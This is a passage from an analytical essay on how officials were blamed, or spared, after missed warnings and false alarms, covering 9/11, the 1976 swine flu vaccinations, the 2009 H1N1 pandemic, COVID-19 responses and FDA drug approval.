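American officials had several warnings on file before September 11. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. On August 6 President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned signs of preparations for hijackings. Later that month agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behavior had alarmed his instructors. None of these warnings gave a date or described the plot, but investigators easily found the records afterward.

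The national commission on the September 11 attacks reported in July 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. Its members also wrote that they had not set out to blame individuals. It is hard to blame any one person for a lack of imagination, since everyone in an agency can share it.

The CIA inspector general's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that the agency and its officers had not carried out some of their responsibilities satisfactorily. It recommended that a board of outsiders review the performance of particular officers, but the CIA's director, Porter Goss, refused to convene one. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Plans No Discipline Over 9/11* reported that his decision covered former director George Tenet and at least 11 others, and that the CIA had not fired or otherwise punished any employee over the attacks.

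Goss gave reasons that would apply to many disasters. According to Fox News, he said the inspector general had not suggested that any one person or group could have prevented the attacks. Fox also reported that half the people named had already retired. According to the Sun Journal, Goss also argued that singling out individuals would send junior officers the wrong message about taking risks. Some formal models similarly recommend forgiving officials who make reasonable mistakes, but Goss was a director forgiving his own agency after the inspector general had found its work unsatisfactory.

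The delay before the criticism became public also protected officials. By the time the CIA released a summary of its inspector general's findings on the September 11 attacks in August 2007, the people criticized in it had left the agency, according to a radio report carried by WYSU (2007). Tenet had resigned in 2004, citing personal reasons, and Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Bush also gained from the crisis, at least at first. His approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before the attacks to 90% two weeks after them, and voters re-elected him in 2004.

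One official did resign under public pressure within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Virginia Buckingham ran the authority responsible for Boston's Logan airport, where two of the four hijacked flights had begun. The airport was visible and had one person in charge, whereas the CIA, the FBI, the aviation regulator and the White House could each blame the others.

*CIA's Bad Show* (2005), a Heritage Foundation opinion piece that condemned Goss's decision, said that as far as its author knew, the CIA had also fired nobody over its prewar intelligence on Iraqi weapons. That intelligence was the opposite mistake, a false alarm, and it helped to justify a war. Tetlock and Mellers used the same two failures to show how critics pushed the agencies from one kind of error to the other and back. If nobody lost a job over either error, the criticism may have changed how analysts worked without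 making either mistake dangerous to their careers.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

In January 1976 flu spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. Laboratory tests found a swine flu virus resembling the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic followed, and the program is the best-documented case of officials taking costly action against a danger that did not appear.

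Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews with most of the people involved. The interviews are good evidence that fear of being blamed for a missed warning can push officials to act. The health secretary, David Mathews, told Neustadt and Fineberg that an official could not face the voters after a deadly pandemic and explain that the odds had been only 2% or 5%. One government scientist imagined the public learning that officials had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator.

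Under the inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F*, an official who acts at those odds purely to avoid blame must expect the penalty for a miss to be at least 20 to 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. But Mathews also said he liked the idea of more vaccination whatever the risk. He and the others were also speaking after the program had failed, when they had good reason to make the choice sound unavoidable.

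David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote the memo that started the program. He argued that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Members of his advisory committee later recalled thinking the odds of an epidemic were between 2% and 20%, but Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility". Two days later Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans. By the time the proposal reached President Gerald Ford, his staff worried that he would look like a penny-pincher if he hesitated.

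Officials could have taken precautions in the spring by stockpiling the vaccine, without committing themselves to the mass vaccination that later caused harm. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travel could spread the flu faster than that. Neustadt and Fineberg regard the failure to discuss Alexander's question as a lost opportunity.

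Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the program. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. The CDC pointed out that ten to twelve of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 would die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a shot. Neustadt and Fineberg fault officials for not explaining this beforehand.

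Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. Their risk seemed to be about eleven times greater than other people's, though still only about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. At those rates, the more than 40 million people vaccinated would have suffered about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the program on December 16. By then surveillance had found only one case of swine flu that nobody could trace directly to pigs.

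Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that if the virus had been spreading, its obvious dangers would have overshadowed the small risk from the vaccine. They are defending their own decision, but the point is sound. The vaccine would have had the same side effects whether or not the virus spread, but because the pandemic never came, those side effects were the program's most visible result.

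Sencer lost his post on February 7, 1977, less than eight weeks after the program stopped. It is hard to say how much the false alarm contributed. Jimmy Carter had become president in January, and his health secretary, Joseph Califano, was replacing the senior health officials. Califano told reporters that he wanted to choose his own director and that Sencer had held the job for ten years. Neustadt and Fineberg confirm that Sencer's long tenure was one reason, but say another was a belief that swine flu had made him less effective. Many of his colleagues thought he had simply been sacrificed, and one epidemiologist said he had been "canned for doing his job".

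Ford lost the election in November, but Neustadt and Fineberg say the program was not much of an issue in the campaign. Sencer's career recovered, and he became New York City's health commissioner in 1982. Thirty years after the program, he and Millar still maintained that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake.

Califano faced a similar decision on the day he removed Sencer. A different flu had broken out in a Florida nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was combined with the swine flu vaccine. Releasing it would again expose people to the risk of paralysis. He asked a new panel of experts to debate the question in front of the public and the press, and television cameras were also present by accident. The panel recommended the vaccine for people at high risk, Califano agreed, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* both approved. The open debate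 seems to have reduced the blame he could expect if the decision went wrong, because the public had heard the same evidence he had.

### The 2009 pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus. The virus spread around the world, so the alarm was partly right. But most cases were mild, and governments had ordered far more vaccine than they could use. France bought 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people.

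Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of swine flu. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, called it a false pandemic and blamed the influence of drug companies. Others pointed out that the WHO had recently edited its online description of a pandemic to remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who helped write the WHO's guidance on flu drugs had received money from the manufacturers. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the organization's secrecy and the waste of public money.

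The WHO asked an outside committee to review its actions. Harvey Fineberg, the coauthor of the swine flu study, chaired the committee. In 2011 the committee criticized the WHO's secrecy about its advisers and its failure to measure severity properly, but found no evidence of malfeasance.

No senior WHO official lost their job over the affair. Margaret Chan, the director-general, won a second term in 2012. Keiji Fukuda, her special adviser on pandemic flu and the main spokesman on it, later took a more senior position. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister who had ordered France's vaccine, was mocked for years but moved to another ministry in 2010.

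Chan later faced the opposite complaint, that the WHO had responded too slowly. It declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, about five months after doctors had identified the outbreak, which killed more than 11,000 people. She kept her job after both the supposed overreaction and the late response, and served until her term ended in 2017. The governments that choose the director-general had criticized both, but they had also made many of the decisions themselves.

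### Eight cases compared

The table lists these cases with three others. The warning entries describe what officials had in writing before the event, and in the two flu cases they describe the alarm itself.

| Case | Was there a precedent? | Was there a specific written warning? | Who lost a post? | How soon? | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yes, Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904 | A "war warning" ten days before, which did not name Hawaii | The Navy and Army commanders in Hawaii | About ten days | Dereliction of duty, according to an inquiry the next month |
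| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Yes, earlier wars with the same countries | Yes, many reports of troop movements and enemy intentions | Elazar, Zeira and Shalev, then Meir | Six months | Misjudged warnings and poor readiness for the officers, lost political support for Meir |
| September 11, 2001 | Partly: earlier al-Qaeda attacks, but none like this | Yes on bin Laden's intentions, no on the date or plot | The head of Logan airport's authority; no CIA employee by dismissal | Seven weeks | Goss said no one person could have prevented the attacks |
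| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes, many banking crises | General warnings about risky lending, but no date | Several bank chiefs and Iceland's prime minister; few leading American regulators | From late 2007 to early 2009 | Heavy losses at banks, the collapse of the government in Iceland |
| October 7, 2023 | Yes, the surprise of 1973 | Yes, a copy of the attack plan | The heads of the army, military intelligence and domestic security; Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority | Six to 20 months for the officials, three years for Netanyahu's bloc | Responsibility for the failure, or loss of trust |
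| Valencia flood, 2024 | Yes, a deadly flood in 1957 | Yes, a red alert that morning | The regional interior minister, then the regional president | Three weeks, then one year | A reshuffle, then admitted mistakes |
| Swine flu, 1976 (false alarm) | Yes, the 1918 pandemic | Yes, Sencer's memo | Sencer | Under eight weeks after the program stopped | A wish for a new director |
| H1N1, 2009 (milder than feared) | Yes, three pandemics in the 20th century | Yes, the WHO's declaration | No senior WHO official | Not applicable | Not applicable |

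The reasons given for an official's departure are the least reliable part of the record. Tenet cited personal reasons, and Califano spoke of rejuvenating an institution. Officials can also leave under pressure that no one acknowledges, so the true number of penalties for both misses and false alarms is probably higher than the official one.

### What the punished misses have in common

Nearly every disaster in the table had a precedent, so the presence of one does little to explain which officials lost their jobs. Of the six disasters that followed missed warnings, the September 11 attacks were the most novel and led to the fewest dismissals. That fits the idea that people excuse officials for failing to foresee something new, but it is only one case.

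Written warnings explain even less about whose careers suffered. The argument from accountability depends on memos and briefings leading investigators to the people who received them. Investigators did find the warnings before September 11, including the now-famous August 2001 brief, but the officials who read it kept their jobs. Warnings before the financial crisis were public. A document can prove that someone knew of a danger without proving that they should have prevented it.

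Whether a single office was responsible is a better guide to career consequences. The commanders in Hawaii were in charge of defending the place Japan attacked. The Agranat Commission noted that only one body in Israel assessed intelligence in 1973, so the commission could easily decide whose assessment had failed. In Valencia, the regional government was responsible for sending emergency alerts to people's phones. By contrast, many agencies shared the work of stopping terrorists in 2001, and several others shared the regulation of American banks.

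In the financial crisis, the people who lost their jobs were again those with a clear responsibility. The chief executives of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup left in late 2007, after their banks reported huge losses on mortgages, though Merrill's took about $160 million in stock and benefits with him. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, won a second term. Timothy Geithner, who had been one of the main supervisors of Wall Street's banks as president of the New York Federal Reserve, became Treasury secretary.

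Iceland went further than any other country by prosecuting its former prime minister. Its three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and protests brought down Geir Haarde's government in January 2009. Parliament then had him charged with neglecting the danger. In 2012 a special court acquitted him of the more serious charges, convicted him only of failing to hold cabinet meetings on important matters, and imposed no punishment. Even in a small country with one obvious leader, a court found it difficult to treat failure to prevent a crisis as an offense.

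Rank also matters, because officers and agency heads usually lost their posts before the politicians above them, and often instead of them. Franklin Roosevelt won another election three years after Pearl Harbor. Dayan survived the Agranat Commission because he had followed his generals' advice, and Netanyahu outlasted the security chiefs of 2023. This weakens the accountability reply where it matters most. Advisers may be able to recommend precautions, but often only a politician can order an expensive one. If the politician can use an adviser's reassurance as a defense, *s* is high for the adviser and low for the politician, who makes the decision.

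Politicians' careers were in more danger when they mishandled a disaster already under way. On the morning of October 29, 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red alert for Valencia, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until after 8 p.m., when many streets were already under water. The flood killed more than 220 people in the region. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, had spent much of the afternoon at lunch with a journalist. He dismissed his interior minister within weeks and stayed in office through a year of protests before announcing his resignation in November 2025.

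Hurricane Katrina shows the same difference between failures of preparation and failures of response. Michael Brown, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, resigned over the rescue effort two weeks after the storm. The weak levees had done more to cause the disaster, but many officials had shaped them over decades, and no comparably prominent person lost a job over them. An official who wants to avoid blame may therefore do better to plan a competent response than to pay for prevention.

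Cost may also help to explain the outcome in Valencia. Sending an alert to people's phones costs almost nothing, so nobody could defend the delay by citing the cost of a false alarm. Elazar's case shows that officials can also be punished for failing to order a costly precaution, but he was a soldier whose job was to be ready for war. A leader who keeps an industry open despite a 5% risk would have a much better defense than Mazón had.

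The two flu cases suggest that officials seldom lose their jobs for wasting money alone. France canceled or threw away most of the vaccine it ordered, and its minister stayed in the government. Sencer lost his job, but his program had also injured people, and a new administration was already looking for reasons to replace him. This makes *F* smaller for a precaution that is merely expensive than for one that does visible harm. A precautionary order that put thousands of people out of work would be closer to Sencer's case than to France's, because the harm would be visible.

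### The cases that leave no record

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember them because Meir resigned and Sencer was removed. Few remember officials who ignored a warning and kept their posts, and if the danger never appeared, nobody had any reason to write about them. Inquiries make the problem worse, since governments tend to appoint them when the public is already angry.

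Successful prevention leaves no event for researchers to count. An official punished for a precaution that worked would appear in the record only as someone who wasted money.

A made-up example shows how misleading the remaining cases can be. In it, 1,000 officials are each warned of a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening. Half take a precaution that always works, and half wait.

- Of the 500 who wait, 25 suffer the disaster, and 20 of those lose their posts.
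- Of the 500 who act, none suffers the disaster. The public sees 500 costly precautions and nothing to show for them, and 50 officials lose their posts.

Only 4% of all the officials who waited lost their posts, compared with 10% of those who acted. A historian who compared the 25 disasters with the apparent false alarms would think waiting was far riskier for an official's career, because 80% of the disasters ended a career and only 10% of the apparent false alarms did. With these penalties, waiting is riskier for a career only if the chance of disaster is above 12.5%.

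Dismissals after famous disasters are therefore evidence about *s* and *M*, but they cannot show whether an official is safer acting or waiting. To find that out, researchers would have to start from warnings instead, recording what officials did about every serious warning an agency received over several decades and following their careers whether or not a disaster followed. This would be practical for floods or disease outbreaks, where agencies receive many warnings. It would be much harder for novel catastrophic risks, because there have been few warnings and people still disagree about which were sound.

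The bias in what people remember could still affect how officials behave. An Israeli general who thinks of Elazar may overestimate the danger of waiting and call up the reserves too readily. Mathews had no example of a health secretary ruined by a pandemic, but he could easily picture himself explaining half a million deaths because he knew what had happened in 1918.

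## How governments were judged for acting early or late on COVID-19

COVID-19 provides a fairer sample than a list of famous failures. Nearly every government learned of the same new virus within a few weeks in early 2020, and some closed borders or ordered people to stay at home much sooner than others. Researchers can therefore compare leaders who acted early with those who waited, and can include leaders who never faced an inquiry.

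COVID-19 was a real danger almost everywhere, so comparing governments that acted early with those that acted late shows very little about how people judge false alarms. It can show how they judge missed threats and justified precautions.

### The first people to warn

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a group chat that patients at his hospital had an illness like SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. He went back to work, caught the virus and died on February 7. His death caused so much public anger that the central government sent investigators, who concluded in March that the police had acted improperly. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologized to his family.

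Nancy Messonnier ran the center for respiratory diseases at the CDC, the American public health agency. On February 25, 2020, she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. Stock prices fell 3% that day, and the press reported that President Donald Trump was furious with her for frightening investors. She soon stopped appearing at public briefings but kept her post until 2021. Schools across the country closed within three weeks of her warning.

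Li and Messonnier were both soon proved right, but their superiors or the police had already reacted. A person who warns of a real danger can therefore be punished before the harm appears, and later vindication may not undo the punishment. Li's case is weaker evidence about false alarms, because the Chinese authorities also wanted to control what people heard about the outbreak. Messonnier's case is closer to what participants in *Crying wolf* feared, because the complaint was about the cost of her warning.

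### Approval in the first months

Leaders who imposed restrictions fared much better than these two. For *Corona Politics* (2020), Herrera, Konradt and colleagues collected polls on 35 governments from January to July 2020. Approval rose almost everywhere in the first four weeks of an outbreak, whatever the government did. By the thirteenth week, approval of governments that had kept case growth low had risen from roughly 41% to 48%, while approval of those with high case growth had returned to its starting level.

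Rising infections hurt leaders' approval mainly where rules were looser. Herrera and colleagues compared approval with an index of how strict each country's rules were, from 0 to 100. At a score of 40, an unusually fast rise in cases (one standard deviation above average) lowered a government's approval by about 6% of its earlier level, or 3 points for a leader who began at 50%. Above a score of 80, they found no significant loss. So the public seems to have excused leaders who imposed strict rules and saw cases rise anyway. A fall in economic activity did not significantly reduce approval.

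A leader who gains approval by acting has a negative *F* in the inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F*, and so has a reason to act however unlikely the danger seems. Some leaders apparently expected acting to lose them approval. Pulejo and Querubín, cited by Herrera and colleagues, found that leaders with an election approaching imposed looser restrictions. If those leaders were trying to save votes, the polls suggest they misjudged the public, much as American legislators underestimated support for disaster preparedness.

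The polls don't prove that strictness caused the approval, since a well-run government might both control a virus and please voters for other reasons. Japan's government also lost more approval than Trump did, although Japan had suffered only about 1,000 deaths by the end of July. *Government Performance and Democracy* (Becher, Longuet Marx and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment in 12 countries that people used information about the economy as well as health when they judged their governments.

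New Zealand was the first prominent electoral test of early action. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a national lockdown in March 2020, when the country had about 100 known cases and no deaths. In October her Labour Party won 50% of the vote, up from 37% three years earlier, and became the first party to win an outright majority since the country adopted proportional representation. The pandemic was probably not the only reason for Labour's win, since the main opposition party had changed leaders twice that year.

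### The American election of 2020

Trump repeatedly told Americans that the virus would disappear, and more than 220,000 of them had died of it by the end of October 2020. If voters heavily punish leaders for underestimating a real threat, the effect should have been visible in the presidential election that November.

The penalty is hard to measure because counties with more Trump supporters also had more cases, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the virus had helped him. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election*, Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth (2020) instead measured the change in Trump's vote share since 2016 in 2,586 counties. They compared counties within the same state and adjusted for differences in population and jobs. Trump lost about 0.13 percentage points for every 100 extra cases per 10,000 people, a result that was only marginally significant.

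They then used the location of meat-processing plants, where cold air and crowding helped the virus spread regardless of the workers' politics. This method produced an estimated loss of about 1.2 points for the same number of cases. It assumes that counties with many meat-processing workers had no other reason to turn away from Trump between the two elections.

Baccini and colleagues conclude that Trump would probably have won with 5% fewer cases, but their estimates are too small to support this. The average county had 244 cases per 10,000 people, so 5% fewer would be a reduction of about 12. Even on the larger estimate, that would have added only 0.15 points to Trump's share and cut Biden's lead by at most 0.3 points. Trump needed at least one of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and Biden won the closest of these, Wisconsin, by 0.6 points.

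Other researchers doubt that the virus cost Trump votes. *The 2020 US Presidential Election*, a working paper on the effects of COVID-19, trade and health insurance, found no evidence that it cost him re-election. Mitchell (2022), in *Covid-19 and the 2020 presidential election*, found that deaths in a county slightly reduced turnout for Biden.

Hart surveyed 1,763 adults in six waves in the spring of 2020 for *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?* (2021), and reminded some of them of the pandemic before asking about their support for Trump. The reminders seem to have lowered his support among Democrats, few of whom were likely to vote for him anyway, and marginally raised it among independents. Among Republicans who were more worried about the virus, the reminders raised his support early on and lowered it later.

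Comparing counties would miss any blame that voters shared nationwide, so the true penalty may have been larger than these studies suggest. But in a country so divided by party, Trump won a slightly higher share of the national vote in 2020 than in 2016, even though he had played down the danger and hundreds of thousands of people had died. He won the presidency back in 2024.

### Officials who acted late

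China was the quickest to dismiss officials. In February 2020 the Communist Party replaced the two heads of Hubei province's health commission, and then the party chiefs of Hubei and of Wuhan, its capital. Wuhan's mayor had said in January that he could not release information about the outbreak without authorization, which suggested that officials above him shared responsibility, but no national leader lost a post. In Israel after the 1973 war, the first penalties also fell on officials below the top leaders.

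In Italy and France, prosecutors investigated national leaders. The Italian case concerned Bergamo, a province where the army carried away coffins because the cemeteries and crematoria were full. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported claims that extending the area the government had sealed off would have saved more than 4,000 lives.

In June 2023 a court in Brescia dismissed the case against former prime minister Giuseppe Conte and his health minister, Roberto Speranza. According to The Local's *Italy's ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023), the judges found no evidence linking the deaths to the decision not to extend the closed area. They also noted that Speranza had adopted the measures his experts proposed. The same defense had protected Moshe Dayan. Victims' relatives called the ruling a slap in the face. Other people blamed Conte for doing too much,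 and an opponent of vaccination had assaulted him at a rally.

The court soon dropped the case against 13 people, including Attilio Fontana, the governor of Lombardy, where Bergamo is located. The last part of the investigation, which concerned infections at a hospital near Bergamo, ended in December 2024. Espansione TV (2024) reported that the Bergamo prosecutors still disputed the reasoning behind the earlier dismissals. Lombardy's voters had re-elected Fontana in February 2023 with about 55% of the vote.

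French judges charged Agnès Buzyn, a former health minister, with endangering lives, but the country's highest court annulled the charge. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a medical newspaper, explained that the offense requires a law or regulation that imposes a specific, clear and immediately recognizable duty of care, and that none of the texts the investigators had cited did so. Euronews (2025) reported in July that Buzyn, her successor Olivier Véran and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe had all been cleared. By then Philippe had announced that he would run for president.

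These cases show how hard it can be to punish an official for failing to act, even when victims are angry and investigators have the records. Someone must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented particular deaths, or that the law required it. Five years under investigation is still a penalty that a future leader might want to avoid, but a law specifying exactly when ministers must act would do more to raise *s*, the chance that they are blamed.

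Britain set up a public inquiry with no power to punish anyone. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarizes the inquiry's verdict on the country's four governments as "too little, too late". Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the lockdown of March 23, 2020, should have begun a week earlier. Modeling suggests this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. Hallett rejected criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down, but found that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

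The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths is less certain than the Inquiry first made it sound. Its summary stated that modeling had "established" the reduction, equal to 48% of deaths in the first wave. Ed Humpherson, head of the statistics regulator, warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that readers could also misunderstand what the figure referred to, because people had already begun to follow voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definite. He maintained that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, a conclusion he said rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

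The Inquiry published these findings more than five years after the delay. Boris Johnson, who was prime minister during the delay, had resigned in 2022 after scandals over parties held during lockdowns and his handling of misconduct allegations against a colleague. Matt Hancock, his health secretary, had resigned in 2021 after cameras caught him embracing an aide in breach of social distancing guidance. Both men lost office over personal conduct, which was much easier to judge than the timing of a lockdown. After the report, bereaved families demanded that Johnson have no further role in public life, according to The Independent's *Covid inquiry latest* (2025).

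Voters had an earlier chance to compare British governments that acted at different speeds. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures in the autumn of 2020 and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. Welsh ministers received advice on October 5 to tighten restrictions but waited until October 23, and England's restrictions were too weak. Yet in May 2021 the governing parties of Scotland and Wales each gained one seat, and Johnson's Conservatives won the parliamentary seat of Hartlepool, which Labour had held for decades. By then, Britain's early vaccination program probably mattered more to many voters than the previous year's delays.

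### Judgments after the emergency

Approval won in 2020 often did not last. The table follows four governments to later elections.

| Government | Position in 2020 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Labour won 50% of the vote in October | Labour won 27% in October 2023 and lost power |
| Australia | Prime Minister Scott Morrison's approval rose by 31 points between February and July, the largest gain among the 35 governments | He lost the election of May 2022 |
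| Taiwan | Officials had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and only seven people died of COVID-19 in 2020 | The ruling party won just five of 22 top local posts in November 2022, then kept the presidency but lost its legislative majority in January 2024 |
| Lombardy | The region had Italy's worst early outbreak | Voters re-elected Fontana in February 2023 |

Taiwan elected its president in January 2020, before voters could judge the pandemic response. Chen Shih-chung, the health minister who led that response, ran for mayor of Taipei in 2022 and lost. Credit for preventing deaths in 2020 did not protect these leaders for long, but these results don't prove that voters were punishing early action. By 2022 Taiwan had experienced vaccine shortages and a large outbreak, New Zealanders were worried about the cost of living in 2023, and local elections often depend on local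 issues.

After the first phase of New Zealand's national inquiry into COVID-19 reported in November 2024, the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles told the Science Media Centre that the country had achieved better health and economic results than most other wealthy countries, and that New Zealanders had spent less time in lockdown than people in many other places. The parties that took office in 2023 had promised a second phase. Neville (2026), in *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, traces this promise to their coalition agreements.

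The second phase examined decisions from February 2021 to October 2022, long after the first lockdown. Chris Lynch Media's *Government response to Covid19 investigation* reported the inquiry's finding that some restrictions went further than public health advice had recommended. Beehive's *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), a government statement on the findings, stressed the length of Auckland's lockdown and the public debt left by pandemic spending. Newstalk ZB reported that the coalition blamed much of the country's economic trouble on the previous Labour government. But Hunt's *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced* (2026) reported that the inquiry had judged the decisions considered and appropriate, though slow in places.

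The sharpest official criticism was therefore that restrictions had lasted too long, not that they had begun too early. This is some reassurance for a leader considering prompt action. But a leader who imposes an emergency measure also has to decide when to end it, and people can blame them for the whole period. Ending it is risky too, because any harm that follows will look like the result of that decision.

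Denmark's government shut down the country's mink industry over a danger that never materialized. In November 2020 Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen told farmers to kill all their mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated virus found on some farms might make future vaccines less effective. The government had no legal power to order this for healthy herds far from any infection. The agriculture minister resigned two weeks later, and the next day health officials said the mutated virus had probably died out.

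An investigating commission concluded in 2022 that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading, though she had not known the order was unlawful. The affair led to an early election that November, but her party had its best result in two decades and she stayed in office. The minister's resignation shows that *F* can include losing a job. Because critics focused on the missing legal authority, we can't tell how much they would have objected to a lawful cull that proved unnecessary.

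### Comparisons with neighboring countries

A death toll alone does not show whether a government performed badly, since the virus might have killed as many people under any leader. Comparisons with similar countries provide a benchmark. They helped both Ardern, who could point to fuller hospitals elsewhere, and critics of governments with more deaths.

*Worst of the Bunch* (Allen and Ahlstrom-Vij, 2024) reports a July 2020 experiment on whether seeing other countries' death tolls changed how 2,917 British citizens rated their government. Some saw a chart of Britain's COVID-19 deaths alone, while others saw the same line above those of nine European countries with fewer deaths. The comparison lowered ratings by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was small, but similar charts had been on television for months, so many participants probably already knew how Britain compared.

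Governments can influence which comparisons people see. The British government showed death tolls from other European countries at its daily briefings until May 2020. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, complained that it had dropped the comparison as soon as Britain had the highest toll in Europe.

People also choose comparisons that suit them. In *Endogenous Benchmarking and Government Accountability* (2023), Becher, Brouard and Stegmueller offered some of their 3,765 participants in Britain, France and Germany a choice of headlines comparing their country favorably or unfavorably with another, without naming a party or newspaper. Participants who had been two standard deviations more satisfied with their government beforehand were 27 percentage points more likely to pick the favorable headline. So even when the figures are public, a leader's supporters may not use them to assign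 blame.

These comparisons were possible because the harm arrived within weeks and countries had made different choices. When a lockdown came late, the deaths followed while the same leaders were still in office, and a nearby country often showed what might have happened instead. If a danger took 20 years to cause harm, voters would have to judge leaders who had already retired. If it struck every country at once, each leader could answer that nobody else had done better.

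Governments that acted early against a danger of that kind would also get no credit. New Zealanders could see what their lockdown had prevented because Italy and Britain locked down only after the virus had spread widely, and suffered many more deaths. If every government had stopped the virus in January 2020, the closed borders and lost jobs would have been as hard to justify as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The same problem arises when one country's precaution protects the whole world, because no unprotected country is left for comparison.

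## Opposite pressures of blame on drug regulators and financial supervisors

In early 2020, COVID-19 was going to spread unless governments intervened. Drug regulators start from the opposite position, because the precaution is already in place and a new drug stays off the market until they approve it. Financial supervisors are more like the governments of early 2020, since a lending boom continues unless they step in. If blame falls mainly on people who act, it should make drug regulators too cautious and financial supervisors too slow to intervene.

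### The case that drug approval is too slow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from people who need it. The victims of a harmful drug have medical records and lawyers, and a congressional committee can ask who signed the approval. Patients who die waiting for a good drug seem to have died of their disease, and their families may never hear that a treatment existed. Critics have long argued that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial.

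Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a drug is safe. If it is, delaying approval for a year to run another trial will lead to 1,000 deaths. If it isn't, approving it now will kill 500 people, whereas the trial would reveal the problem. On average, approving the drug now prevents 950 deaths and causes 25. But suppose the reviewer expects certain blame for a harmful approval and only a 2% chance of equal blame for a deadly delay. The risk of blame is then 5% for approval and 1.9% for delay, so a reviewer who only minimizes blame will wait. If patients organized and raised the 2% chance to 10%, the risk of blame for delay would be 9.5%, and the reviewer would approve the drug.

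The FDA's best-known success was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up its approval in 1960 and 1961, and President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Like New Zealand's government in 2020, she received credit for prevention because people could see in other countries what would have happened without it. Also in 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it.

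*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article that condemns regulatory delay, recounts two early attempts to measure the harm done by this law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the amendments had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving their safety. A year later William Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer for new drugs than patients in other developed countries. Neither finding shows that fear of blame caused the delay, because a law that demands more evidence would slow down even officials who had no such fear.

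The same article cites a calculation of how strict the FDA should be. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer patients, who have little to lose, the calculation puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8%. For some less deadly diseases, it puts the best threshold below 2.5%. A single standard can therefore be too strict for some patients and too lax for others even if regulators don't fear blame.

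### What makes the FDA decide faster

By the 1970s, critics of the FDA had split into two camps. According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, one camp thought the agency approved drugs too readily, the other thought it rejected them too readily, and there was no obvious way to decide who was right. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied why some drugs are approved faster than others, a narrower question that data can answer.

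In research published in 2002, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease had received more newspaper coverage and had a wealthier patient organization. If officials feared blame only for harmful approvals, these factors would make no difference. Officials apparently also respond to blame for delay when somebody is in a position to voice it.

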